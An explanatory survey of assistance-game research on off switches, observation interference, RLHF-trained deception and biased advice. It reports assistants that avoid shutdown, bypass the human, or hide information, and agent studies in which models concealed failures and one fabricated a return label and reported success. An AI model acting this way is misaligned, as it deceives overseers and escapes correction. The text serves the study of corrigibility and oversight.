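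The human and the assistant still need a convention, because the reverse code, in which two staples mean "make paperclips" and two paperclips mean "make staples", is also an equilibrium, with an average payoff of 68.28. If the human uses the ordinary code and the assistant uses the reverse, the average falls to about 25. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the problem of choosing between several optimal plans but leave it for later work.

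They also simulated a human steering a robot around a map while the robot tried to infer which places were valuable. When the human performed the task as well as possible, they went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A human who was trying to teach the robot also visited the other good places. The researchers tested 500 randomly chosen payoffs based on three features of the map and 500 based on ten. The robot did better after teaching in both cases.

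An assistant may not know whether someone is teaching it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares the error of assuming that a person is teaching when they are not with the reverse error, and its result holds for any common-payoff game.

1. A literal human performs the task as if nobody were learning from it. A literal assistant makes the best reply to that human.
2. A teaching human makes the best reply to the literal assistant, so this pair does at least as well as the literal pair.
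3. A more sophisticated assistant makes the best reply to the teaching human. If it meets a literal human instead, it cannot do better than the literal assistant, which was already the best reply to that human.

A teaching human with a literal assistant therefore does at least as well as a literal human with an assistant that expects teaching. If designers don't know which kind of human their assistant will work with, the literal assistant has the better worst case.

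### Helping to build a house

The first assistance games that researchers solved had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps a player build a house in a small version of the video game Minecraft, but only the player can see the plan. Both gain 1 point for every block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose 1 point for every mistake.

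An assistant trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, hardly helped the player. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. It improved slightly when the researchers rewarded it only for the blocks it placed itself. But they warn that this reward could be dangerous, because it would give the assistant a reason to stop the player from building so that it could do the work itself.

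AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the player will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to plan ahead. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with two assistants modelled on the way companies train language models. The results with a simulated player were:

| Assistant | Player's building actions | House completed | Built by assistant |
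|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90.0% | – |
| Trained to predict the player's actions | 240 | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Trained further to imitate a human helper | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, after it built a wall too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

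The experiment shows that a program can find a good reply to a fixed model of human behaviour in a very large game, but not that people and assistants will find the best joint plan. The researchers built this model from 18 recorded sessions with five people, combining imitation with planning. Simulated players that only maximised the payoff were much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly.

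### The off-switch game

An assistant with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* whether this reason disappears if the assistant's goal is to give the human what she wants but it is unsure what that is.

The assistant has an action in mind that is worth *U* to the human. She knows *U*, which may be negative, while the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. The assistant can

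- act at once, for a payoff of *U*;
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either let it go ahead or switch it off.

A rational human lets the assistant act exactly when *U* is at least 0. Waiting therefore yields *U* or 0, whichever is greater. In every state this is at least as good as acting and at least as good as switching off, so it is at least as good on average. The gain from waiting is

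Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) ≥ 0

Δ is strictly positive if the assistant thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. If the action looks good on average, Δ is the probability that it is harmful multiplied by the average harm when it is, because the human prevents that harm.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the value of asking with an assistant that could book its user an expensive hotel. Suppose the booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, the user agrees only when the value is positive, which happens 60 per cent of the time. Those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The assistant still gains by asking when it is more confident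 that the user wants the booking, but the gain falls from 8 to 0.5.

The argument requires the human's decision to depend on *U*. If the off switch worked at random, the expected payoff from waiting would be a weighted average of E[U] and 0, and the assistant could do at least as well by choosing the better of the two. The assistant therefore has a reason to let its user switch it off, but this reason doesn't extend to random shutdowns.

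The model also assumes that the human judges correctly, that the assistant's probabilities and understanding of the payoff are right, that there is only one decision, and that asking does not reduce the payoff. In the second hotel example, the assistant should book at once if interrupting the user would lower the user's payoff by more than 0.5.

### When the human can make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves give an example in which an assistant should not defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car has little doubt about where to go and the toddler is a poor judge. For a normally distributed *U* with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

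Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the assistant act, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with *U*. C is the event that the human overrules the assistant's best guess. Waiting is worth more if the assistant is uncertain and the human's choices respond strongly to what is good for her, and less if the action is clearly good or clearly bad and she is likely to overrule the assistant anyway.

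Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how few mistakes it can take. Suppose the user of the confident hotel assistant gives the wrong answer with probability ε, perhaps because the assistant mishears her or because she is deceiving herself. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

If ε is above about 1.2 per cent, this is less than 40, so the assistant should book without asking. The less confident assistant, for which booking is worth only 10, should ask unless the user is wrong more than 31 per cent of the time.

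Free information never hurts a team that chooses its best plan, yet an answer can be worth less than nothing. Neth explains that an assistant that defers has to obey the answer, while one that listens can still overrule it. With a 2 per cent error rate, deferring is worth 39.7 and listening is worth 40, because an assistant that listens would book the hotel whatever it heard.

Neth accepts that an assistant with a reasonable prior is right to overrule a probable mistake, but points out that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify preferences exactly. If they now have to get the prior right, they face a similar problem. Whether this is a concern depends on whether the team model applies. In a team, the human and the assistant share a prior, so the human would have approved of the assistant's policy before either of them saw anything. Neth is worried about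 an assistant whose prior the human would reject.

Neth also questions whether an assistant would always value information. The usual proof assumes that the assistant maximises expected payoff and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is NP-hard, so a real system will at best approximate it. Some theories of choice that give extra weight to the worst outcomes also sometimes recommend avoiding information because it could mislead. Designers could avoid building assistants that follow such theories, but Neth argues that many people are cautious in this way and might want their assistants to be too.

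Neth argues that even if such failures are rare, a single one could be irreversible. In one of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange, and an assistant confident enough in the plan might carry it out without asking.

### When the payoff itself is wrong

According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers disagree about whether an assistant's refusal to defer in such cases is desirable or a flaw. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that it is a flaw, using the example of an assistant whose programmers have made a mistake.

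In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two values of θ are equally likely. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the assistant calculates the risky action's value as 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1. The assistant does not consider that its payoff function could contain an error.

A faulty assistant always takes the risky action, because it values the action at 2 or more whatever θ is. In 5 per cent of cases, the assistant is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. Even if she got 2 in all other cases, her average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6. An off switch does not help if the assistant decides whether to obey it. The assistant learns something about θ from the human's instruction, but because it has the sign wrong, no value of θ makes switching off look better to it than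 carrying on.

If the programmers instead hard-code the assistant to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and switch the assistant off if it starts on the risky one. She then gets 1 from a working assistant and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty assistant that knows about the switch may find a way to avoid situations in which she can use it. Rewarding shutdown can make a working assistant switch itself off. Compensating the assistant for whatever it loses by shutting down works only if avoiding the switch would leave it worse off. If avoiding the switch benefits it even slightly, the assistant will avoid it.

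The theorem requires the assistant to have correct beliefs about a correctly specified payoff, so Carey's example does not contradict it. A faulty assistant and its user are not a team, since they maximise different things. Carey objects that people most need an off switch when something has gone wrong, and a programming error could also remove the assistant's reason to obey the switch. Carey therefore prefers safeguards that depend only on one small, verified part of the system.

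*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also proposes a design that does not rely on uncertainty. It gives the assistant several separate payoffs and ranks those for safety above the one for its task. The assistant then has no incentive to give up safety for a large gain on the task, but designers still have to specify the safety payoffs correctly.

### When each side knows something the other does not

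Suppose now everyone judges perfectly and the payoff is exactly right. The original off-switch game still assumes that the human knows everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The human and the assistant each observe something about the state, and the assistant then acts, switches itself off or waits for the human's decision, as before.

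In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has either legacy code for the job, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code has a payoff of 0, and running it has the following payoffs.

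| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to judge by the version alone. With version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. With version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees.

The assistant can do better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The table compares these two plans with what the pair could do if both knew everything.

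| Version and code | Always ask | Ask only about modern code | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, legacy | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.0, modern | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0, legacy | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2.0, modern | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 1 | 7/4 | 2 |

The second plan is the best available without communication. It does better because a user with version 1.0 would have refused legacy code that works on her computer. Under it, the assistant bypasses the off switch half the time, although the user is rational and the two want exactly the same thing.

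### What a question reveals

Under this plan, a user who receives a question can infer that the code is modern, so asking is a signal, like pushing the trolley to a multiple of 7. In this example, she would give the same answers without the inference, because agreeing if the version is 2.0 and refusing if it is 1.0 is also best on average.

The inference matters in another of Garber and colleagues' games, which we can describe with coins. The human and the assistant each toss a coin and see only their own. The assistant's action earns 2 if the coins differ and loses 1 if they match. If the assistant always asks, the action is worth 0.5 on average whichever way the human's coin lands, so she always agrees.

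A better plan is for the assistant to act on heads and ask on tails. The human then knows that a question means tails, so she agrees if her own coin shows heads and refuses if it shows tails. Their average payoff rises to 0.75. They could also reverse the plan, with the assistant asking on heads. If the assistant follows one plan and the human follows the other, their average payoff is zero.

### Who should decide

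Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, there is an optimal plan that leaves the decision to that side. Under this plan, the assistant always asks if the human is the better-informed side and never asks if the assistant is. This holds even if neither knows the whole state, because the better-informed side can work out what the two would have done together and do it alone. The original off-switch game is a special case in which the assistant has no information of its own.

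Complete communication has the same effect. In the file example, the assistant and the user would earn 2 if the assistant told her whether the code is legacy or modern and then always asked for her decision. They would also earn 2 if she told the assistant her version and it never asked.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) instead lists conditions under which an assistant of this kind never stays on when a vigilant human would switch it off. One condition is that the assistant knows what the human has observed, which it doesn't in the file example.

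### Better information can mean fewer questions

One might expect that giving the human more information would move the game towards the case in which the assistant always asks. Garber and colleagues show that it can do the opposite. In a second version of the file example, the user's system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B. The payoffs for running it are:

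| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that the user can see only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. If it starts with 1, running the code is worth −0.75 on average, so she refuses. If it starts with 2, she agrees. The assistant's best plan is to ask every time, which earns them an average of 1.

Now suppose she sees the full version number. If the assistant still always asks, she refuses with version 1.0 and agrees with the other two.

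| Version and code | First digit, always ask | Full version, always ask | Full version, ask only about B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, type A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.0, type B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1, type A | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 1.1, type B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.0, type A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.0, type B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 1 | 7/6 | 4/3 |

Her answers are now right for type B. For type A they are wrong with both older versions, because she refuses with 1.0, where the code would work, and agrees with 1.1, where it fails. The assistant does better by running type A without asking. Her extra information raises the payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant now asks only half the time.

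Giving the assistant less information can also lead it to ask less. In another example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. There are few, some or many bugs, and an assistant that can tell which should ask first unless there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it does best to ask only when there are few. It then asks in a third of cases instead of two thirds, and the average payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

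A wider communication channel from the assistant to the human can have a similar effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the assistant faces one of three situations, two of which can be made arbitrarily rare.

- With no messages, the assistant should always ask, and the average payoff is 7.5.
- With two messages, it can act alone in the common situation and ask only in the rare ones, using the messages to say which one it is in. The average rises to 9.75.
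- With three messages, it can report everything and always ask, for an average of 10.25.

The second case needs a small correction. With the exact payoffs given, the assistant can also earn 9.75 by always asking and using one message for both the common situation and a rare one, which ties with acting alone in the common situation. If the two small losses in the common situation are a tenth smaller, acting alone there is strictly better.

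As in other teams, the best achievable payoff never falls when either side gains private information or when a channel between them can carry more. But how often the assistant should ask depends on which combinations of cases the two can together tell apart, and new information can make a better combination available that requires more questions or fewer.

Garber and colleagues argue that plans with fewer questions may be objectionable even when they give the human a higher payoff in the model, because that payoff may leave out part of what she cares about. A plan that maximises it could then bypass her in cases where she would have objected. They suggest that designers may have to choose between a higher modelled payoff and more deference.

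### A human who reads nothing into being asked

The best plan may require the human to work out what a question implies. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores such implications and decides only from her own observations. She resembles a level-1 player in the level-k theory described earlier. Her answers and the assistant's best reply to them are easy to compute, whereas finding the best joint plan is NP-hard.

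With such a human, the assistant may still ask less when she becomes better informed. The three-version example works without any change, because she gives the same answers whether or not she draws the inference. What changes is that more information for her can now lower the payoff. Suppose there are three equally likely situations that only she can observe, and two equally likely types of code that only the assistant can observe:

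| Situation | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she can tell all three situations apart, she agrees only in situation 1, because running the code in situation 2 is worth −0.5 on average. The assistant's best reply is always to ask, and the average payoff is 1/3.

If she can tell only whether she is in situation 3, she agrees to run the code in the other two, where it is worth 0.25 on average. The assistant can then ask her when it has type A and switch itself off when it has type B. This avoids the loss of 3 and keeps the gain of 2, so the average payoff rises to 0.5.

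A human who realised that a question means type A would agree in situations 1 and 2 and get a payoff of 1/2, even with full knowledge of her situation. But if she doesn't reason this way, the assistant could raise their shared payoff by keeping her from telling situations 1 and 2 apart.

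## An AI assistant that hides things to inform

In that last example, a perfectly loyal assistant could help a human by keeping her from seeing something. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies when this happens in assistance games where the human and the assistant may each see only part of the situation.

An action by the assistant is observation-interfering if it gives the human strictly less information about the state than some other action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. One observation is strictly less informative than another if the human could produce it from the other by adding noise, but not the reverse. An assistant that skips a report because the work is urgent is not interfering, since writing the report would have delayed the work.

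Emmons and colleagues find that an assistant with exactly the same goals as the human may still interfere if it has something to tell her or learn from her, or if she makes mistakes.

### Filtering a list

Suppose the human wants to install CUDA, software that lets programs run on graphics chips. There are ten versions, and her computer can list the ones available. Only some versions are compatible with her other software, and only the assistant knows which. It can't send her messages, but it can remove versions from the list before she sees it. Both get a payoff of 1 if she installs a version that is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise. At least one such version always exists.

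The assistant should remove every incompatible version. Whatever she then picks from the list will work, so the payoff is 1. If the assistant leaves the list unchanged, she has to guess, and with all the possible combinations equally likely, she succeeds only 53 per cent of the time.

Each removal is observation-interfering, because leaving the list alone would have shown the human more and changed nothing else. Yet every optimal plan in this game involves removals. The human can treat the list as complete and pick any version on it, so she doesn't need to decode anything, unlike the evening worker with the trolley.

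This is consistent with the result that better information never lowers a team's best payoff. If she knows the assistant's policy, or strategy, neither the shortened list nor the complete one is strictly more informative than the other. Suppose she sees only versions 3 and 7. If she knows nothing about how the assistant chose them, she learns only that they are available. If she knows that it removes exactly the incompatible versions, she also learns that both will work. She can't tell whether version 5 is unavailable or incompatible, but she would have learned nothing about compatibility from the complete list.

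Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, for whole policies. A policy interferes if another policy with the same effects would give strictly more information to a human who knows which policy the assistant is following. Removing the incompatible versions does not interfere in this sense. They prove that every game has an optimal plan in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere:

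1. Take an optimal plan and suppose that the assistant's policy does interfere. Some other policy then has the same effects and gives the human better observations.
2. Let the assistant switch to that policy. As in any team, better observations cannot lower the best payoff, since the human can add the noise back herself. There is therefore an optimal plan with the new policy too.
3. There may be infinitely many policies, so repeating this step might never end. Instead, choose the optimal policy that leaves the human least uncertain about the state on average. No policy with the same effects can be more informative.

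A similar argument shows that an assistant with no private information never needs to take an interfering action, as long as the human plays her part of the best plan.

### Disguising a choice

In the next example, the human has the private information. She must choose between two machines in a computing cluster for a job, and the assistant later chooses one for another of her jobs. Some machines have graphics chips and others have only ordinary processors, made by Intel or AMD. The type matters much more to her than the brand, and the assistant knows neither preference. A good choice is worth 1 for the first job and 10 for the second.

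Suppose both machines on offer have ordinary processors, one from each brand. If the assistant shows her this, she picks her favourite brand and reveals nothing about the type she prefers. But the assistant can make one of them look like a graphics machine. She then picks the type she prefers, which tells the assistant what to choose later. If her preferences are independent and equally likely to go either way, the average payoffs are:

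| Plan | First job | Second job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True choice, she picks her favourite brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Disguised choice, she picks her favourite type | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True choice, she picks machine 1 to mean "graphics" and machine 2 to mean "ordinary" | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True choice, she picks her favourite brand and tells the assistant her favourite type | 1 | 10 | 11 |

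The third plan shows that the assistant can avoid interfering without losing anything, as the theorem requires. But she must follow a prearranged code instead of choosing what she wants from the first job, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible. If she chooses what she likes and has no other way to communicate with the assistant, every optimal plan involves the disguise. The disguise counts as interference even for someone who knows the assistant's policy.

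Under the fourth plan, she has to send a message. Emmons and colleagues accept that an assistant with a single decision to make should just ask, but think asking before each of many decisions would be cumbersome.

### Showing an error-prone human less detail

Now suppose neither side has private information, but the human makes mistakes. She is about to run a command with one of two options. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with all four possibilities equally likely. The assistant can show her the full manual page, with the exact values, or a summary that indicates only which option is better.

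Emmons and colleagues assume that she is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × its expected payoff). If β is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always chooses the better option. With β = 1, the full page leads to an expected payoff of

½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1) = ½ × 6.994 + ½ × 0.731 = 3.86

With the summary, the better option is worth 4 on average, so the expected payoff is

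4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) = 4 × 0.982 = 3.93

With the full page, she can see when little is at stake, and in those cases she chooses wrongly 27 per cent of the time. The summary hides the stakes, so she always chooses as if 4 were at stake and is wrong only 1.8 per cent of the time.

Emmons and colleagues introduce the example by noting that people are more likely to misinterpret a long page, but the human in their model understands both documents perfectly and makes mistakes only when choosing. The summary therefore helps a fairly careful person but not a careless one. At β = 0.1, the full page is worth 2.60 and the summary 2.39, and the summary is better only when β is above about 0.77. A person who misreads long documents would have a separate reason to prefer the summary.

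### What a communication channel changes

If the assistant can send the human unlimited free messages that she understands, there is always an optimal plan without interfering actions. In the software example, it could name a compatible version. If she can also send such messages, the assistant no longer needs to disguise choices, and she can pick what she likes. The assistant might still interfere even with these channels, since filtering the list would still earn 1.

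They don't remove the reason for showing the summary. Nobody in that example has private information to report, and knowing the exact stakes makes her choose worse.

Real messages also take time to read, and people and assistants may misunderstand each other. Emmons and colleagues therefore expect interference to matter in practice even when an assistant can send text.

### How much should the assistant hide?

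Hiding something can convey the assistant's information but destroy the human's. Emmons and colleagues simulated this trade-off in a game with five products. Each product's payoff is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number of every product, and the assistant sees the second number of some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the human chooses among the rest by the first number alone. The assistant does best by hiding the products with the lowest second numbers, counting any it can't see as 0.5.

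The simulations used 30,000 trials for each setting. For a human who never makes mistakes, the averages can also be worked out exactly:

| Second numbers the assistant sees | Best number of products to hide | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 2 or 3 | 1.42 |

Hiding nothing earns 1.33 in every row. The assistant should hide more as it learns more, but the gain is small. If an assistant that saw all five numbers could tell them to the human, the average would rise to 1.48.

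The human's mistakes also affect how much to hide. When the assistant sees two of the numbers, the average payoffs are:

| Products hidden | Human chooses at random | Human never makes mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If the human chooses at random, the assistant should hide all but one product, which amounts to choosing for her. But in the manual-page example, where hiding detail could not stop the human from choosing the worse option, the most careless human did better with more detail.

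Real people can benefit from having fewer options. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. When an AI program ruled out some of the burning tiles they could act on, players scored about 30 per cent higher than people playing alone, and over 2 per cent higher than the program playing alone. The ruled-out tiles stayed visible in a faded colour, however, so the program didn't hide anything.

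### Why training on human feedback can reward hiding errors

An optimal assistant may also take an extra step to reveal bad news. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant installs software on a machine with logging turned off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. If the assistant first turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and the average payoff is 0.5.

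Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the assistant's attempts at a task and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when these people see only part of what the assistant did.

In one of their examples, the assistant can skip an installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with error messages hidden. A silent log could mean either that it skipped the installation or that it hid a failure. Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 1, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −2.5 and skipping 0. The average scores then depend on how suspicious evaluators are of a silent log:

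| Assistant's action | True value | Score if evaluators think 10% of silent logs hide a failure | Score if they think 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 0 | −0.25 | −2.25 |
| Install, show errors | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Install, hide errors | −0.75 | 0.38 | −0.63 |

Trusting evaluators reward the worst action. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the assistant looks better by making evaluators overestimate its performance more. Suspicious evaluators reward attempting an installation that isn't worth attempting, because skipping it would look like a cover-up. This is overjustification, in which the assistant gives up real value so that evaluators underestimate its performance less.

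Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines the evaluators' observations, any policy that looks better than the best one but is actually worse must show at least one of these faults. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so a worse policy can look better only if its overestimate is larger than the best policy's or its underestimate is smaller.

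As with the filtered list, the effect of hiding depends on whether the other party knows the policy. Evaluators who knew that the assistant always hides errors would score a log that shows no errors at −2.5, so hiding would gain the assistant nothing. The trained assistant and its evaluators are not a team, because the assistant maximises their estimate of the payoff instead of the payoff itself.

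Training can account for what evaluators don't see. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best action, while a version that modelled the evaluators' limited view found it in three. In the fourth, that version still hid errors, because the feedback didn't contain enough information to rule this out. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if evaluators' mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, a sufficiently capable agent is certain to generalise in an undesirable way, for instance by predicting the evaluators' verdict instead of answering honestly.

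### Evidence from trained models

The best-known experiment on this question is disputed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people without making them correct more often. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* found that in a test about short stories, the program that scored the answers was not given the story. The model was given so little of it that it could not have worked out the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. In a replication that fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. The replication covered only one of the experiments and had no human evaluators, and the post accepts that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

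More recent tests leave little doubt that AI agents sometimes hide failures. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models tasks with broken tools or missing files. When the models could not open a file they needed, they failed to report this in anywhere from 27.5 per cent of cases (GPT-4.1) to 97.5 per cent (Kimi K2).

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday office and shopping tasks under pressures such as faulty tools or conflicting orders. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misleading reports in 24.8 per cent of the runs that the researchers' AI judge could classify, GPT-6 Astra in 1.7 per cent and Claude Opus 5 in none. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label but could not read the attachment. One agent told the user this, while another wrote its own "return label", sent it under the original filename and reported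 success. The agent that made up the label received the higher score for completing the task.

Neither experiment shows that the behaviour comes from training on human feedback. But the return label shows how a score based on visible results can favour an agent that hides a failure.

### Telling helpful filtering from deception

To tell whether an assistant was helping when it removed version 5 from a list, an observer needs to know whether version 5 was compatible, whether the assistant knew this, and what the human understood about the list. If the human knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions, and it does so, she has no false beliefs. Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can always form accurate beliefs, even if she remains uncertain.

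Their definitions alone are not a test for deception. An assistant that knows a door is locked and doesn't try the handle counts as interfering, because trying it would have shown the human this. An assistant that withholds something the human already knows may count too.

In practice, auditors compare an agent's report with a record of what it did. Zhang and colleagues count an omission as concealment if the agent already knew a material fact and left it out of a report that implied completeness or should have included it. They don't count a failure that the agent openly reports. By this standard, an assistant that presents the filtered list as "the available versions" is probably concealing something, while one that calls it "the versions that will work for you" is not, even though the list and the payoff are the same.

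Such an audit checks what the agent reported but not why, so it would flag an assistant that silently filtered information for the human's benefit. Checking each statement for accuracy isn't enough either, because *DecepEval* (2026) finds that agents under pressure can mislead without making up facts.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect deception from a model's internal activity while it processed the agents' transcripts. They caught 57 per cent of the runs with outright false claims, using a threshold set to give false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns. But only two of the 39 deceptive runs in this test involved anything other than outright false claims, so the test provides little evidence about omissions.

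Asking assistants to disclose their filters would make many cases easier to judge. A note that incompatible versions are missing would be easy to add and would correct any false impression. Disclosure is harder for the disguised choice, because labeling each disguise would defeat its purpose. The assistant could still tell the human in advance that some of the choices she sees will be disguised. As long as other choices are real, she has no reason to answer differently.

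## An adviser whose interests differ slightly

Real principals and advisers seldom have exactly the same interests. If their payoffs differ slightly, the loss may be small, but in some games even a tiny difference eliminates almost everything the pair could have gained.

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of biased advice in 1982. The storage tank from the section on firms illustrates its simplest version. As before, the inspector (the adviser) reports on the level *t*, and the pump operator (the principal) sets the pump for level *a* and loses (*a* − *t*)². But the inspector now prefers a slightly higher setting than the operator does, perhaps because inspectors get the blame for overflows, and loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)². The bias *b* is the distance between the adviser's and the principal's preferred actions in the same state. The inspector can use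 as many different messages as they like.

### Why the reports become vague

Exact, honest reports are not an equilibrium for any bias *b* above zero, because if the operator took every reported number at face value, the inspector would report *t* + *b* instead of *t*. Vaguer reports can still be an equilibrium.

1. The operator answers each message with some setting, so the inspector in effect chooses from a menu of settings and picks the one closest to *t* + *b*. The levels that lead to the same setting therefore form an interval.
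2. The operator, knowing this, sets the pump for the midpoint of the interval.
3. At the boundary between two neighbouring intervals, the inspector doesn't mind which setting the operator chooses. The boundary level plus *b* must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints, which makes each interval 4*b* wider than the one below it.
4. The widths add up to 1. With *N* intervals, the lowest has width 1/N − 2b(N − 1), which is positive only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. This limits how many intervals there can be.

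As before, an interval of width *w* adds w³/12 to the expected loss. Adding these up gives the operator an expected loss of

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The left-hand term is the loss from *N* equal intervals, and the other is the extra loss because the intervals are unequal.

With a bias of 0.1, the inspector can report at most two intervals, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. The operator sets the pump for 0.15 or 0.65 and loses 0.031 on average. With a bias of 0.01, up to seven intervals are possible, with widths rising from 0.023 to 0.263, and the average loss is 0.0033. The inspector is precise about low levels and vague about high ones, because an upward-biased inspector would like to claim that the tank is nearly full anyway. The equilibria with the most intervals are the best ones. Each smaller number of intervals gives another equilibrium, down to a single interval, which is babbling.

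The vagueness hurts the inspector too. The inspector's expected loss is always *b*² more than the operator's. With a bias of 0.1, it is 0.041, compared with 0.01 if the operator knew the exact level, so the inspector would make a binding promise to report honestly if that were possible.

### Letting the adviser decide

The operator could instead let the inspector set the pump. The inspector would then choose *t* + *b* every time, and the operator would lose *b*².

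| Bias | Intervals | Operator's loss with the best communication | Operator's loss if the inspector decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22 | 0.00033 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.09 |

For small biases, the loss from communication is about *b*/3, so with a bias of 0.01 the operator loses about 33 times as much by asking for advice as by handing over the decision. The economist Wouter Dessein compared communication with delegation in 2002. In this model, delegation is better whenever the inspector's messages could convey any information, because with two or more intervals the second term of the loss from communication is at least *b*², the loss from delegation. The operator should decide alone only if the bias is above 0.29.

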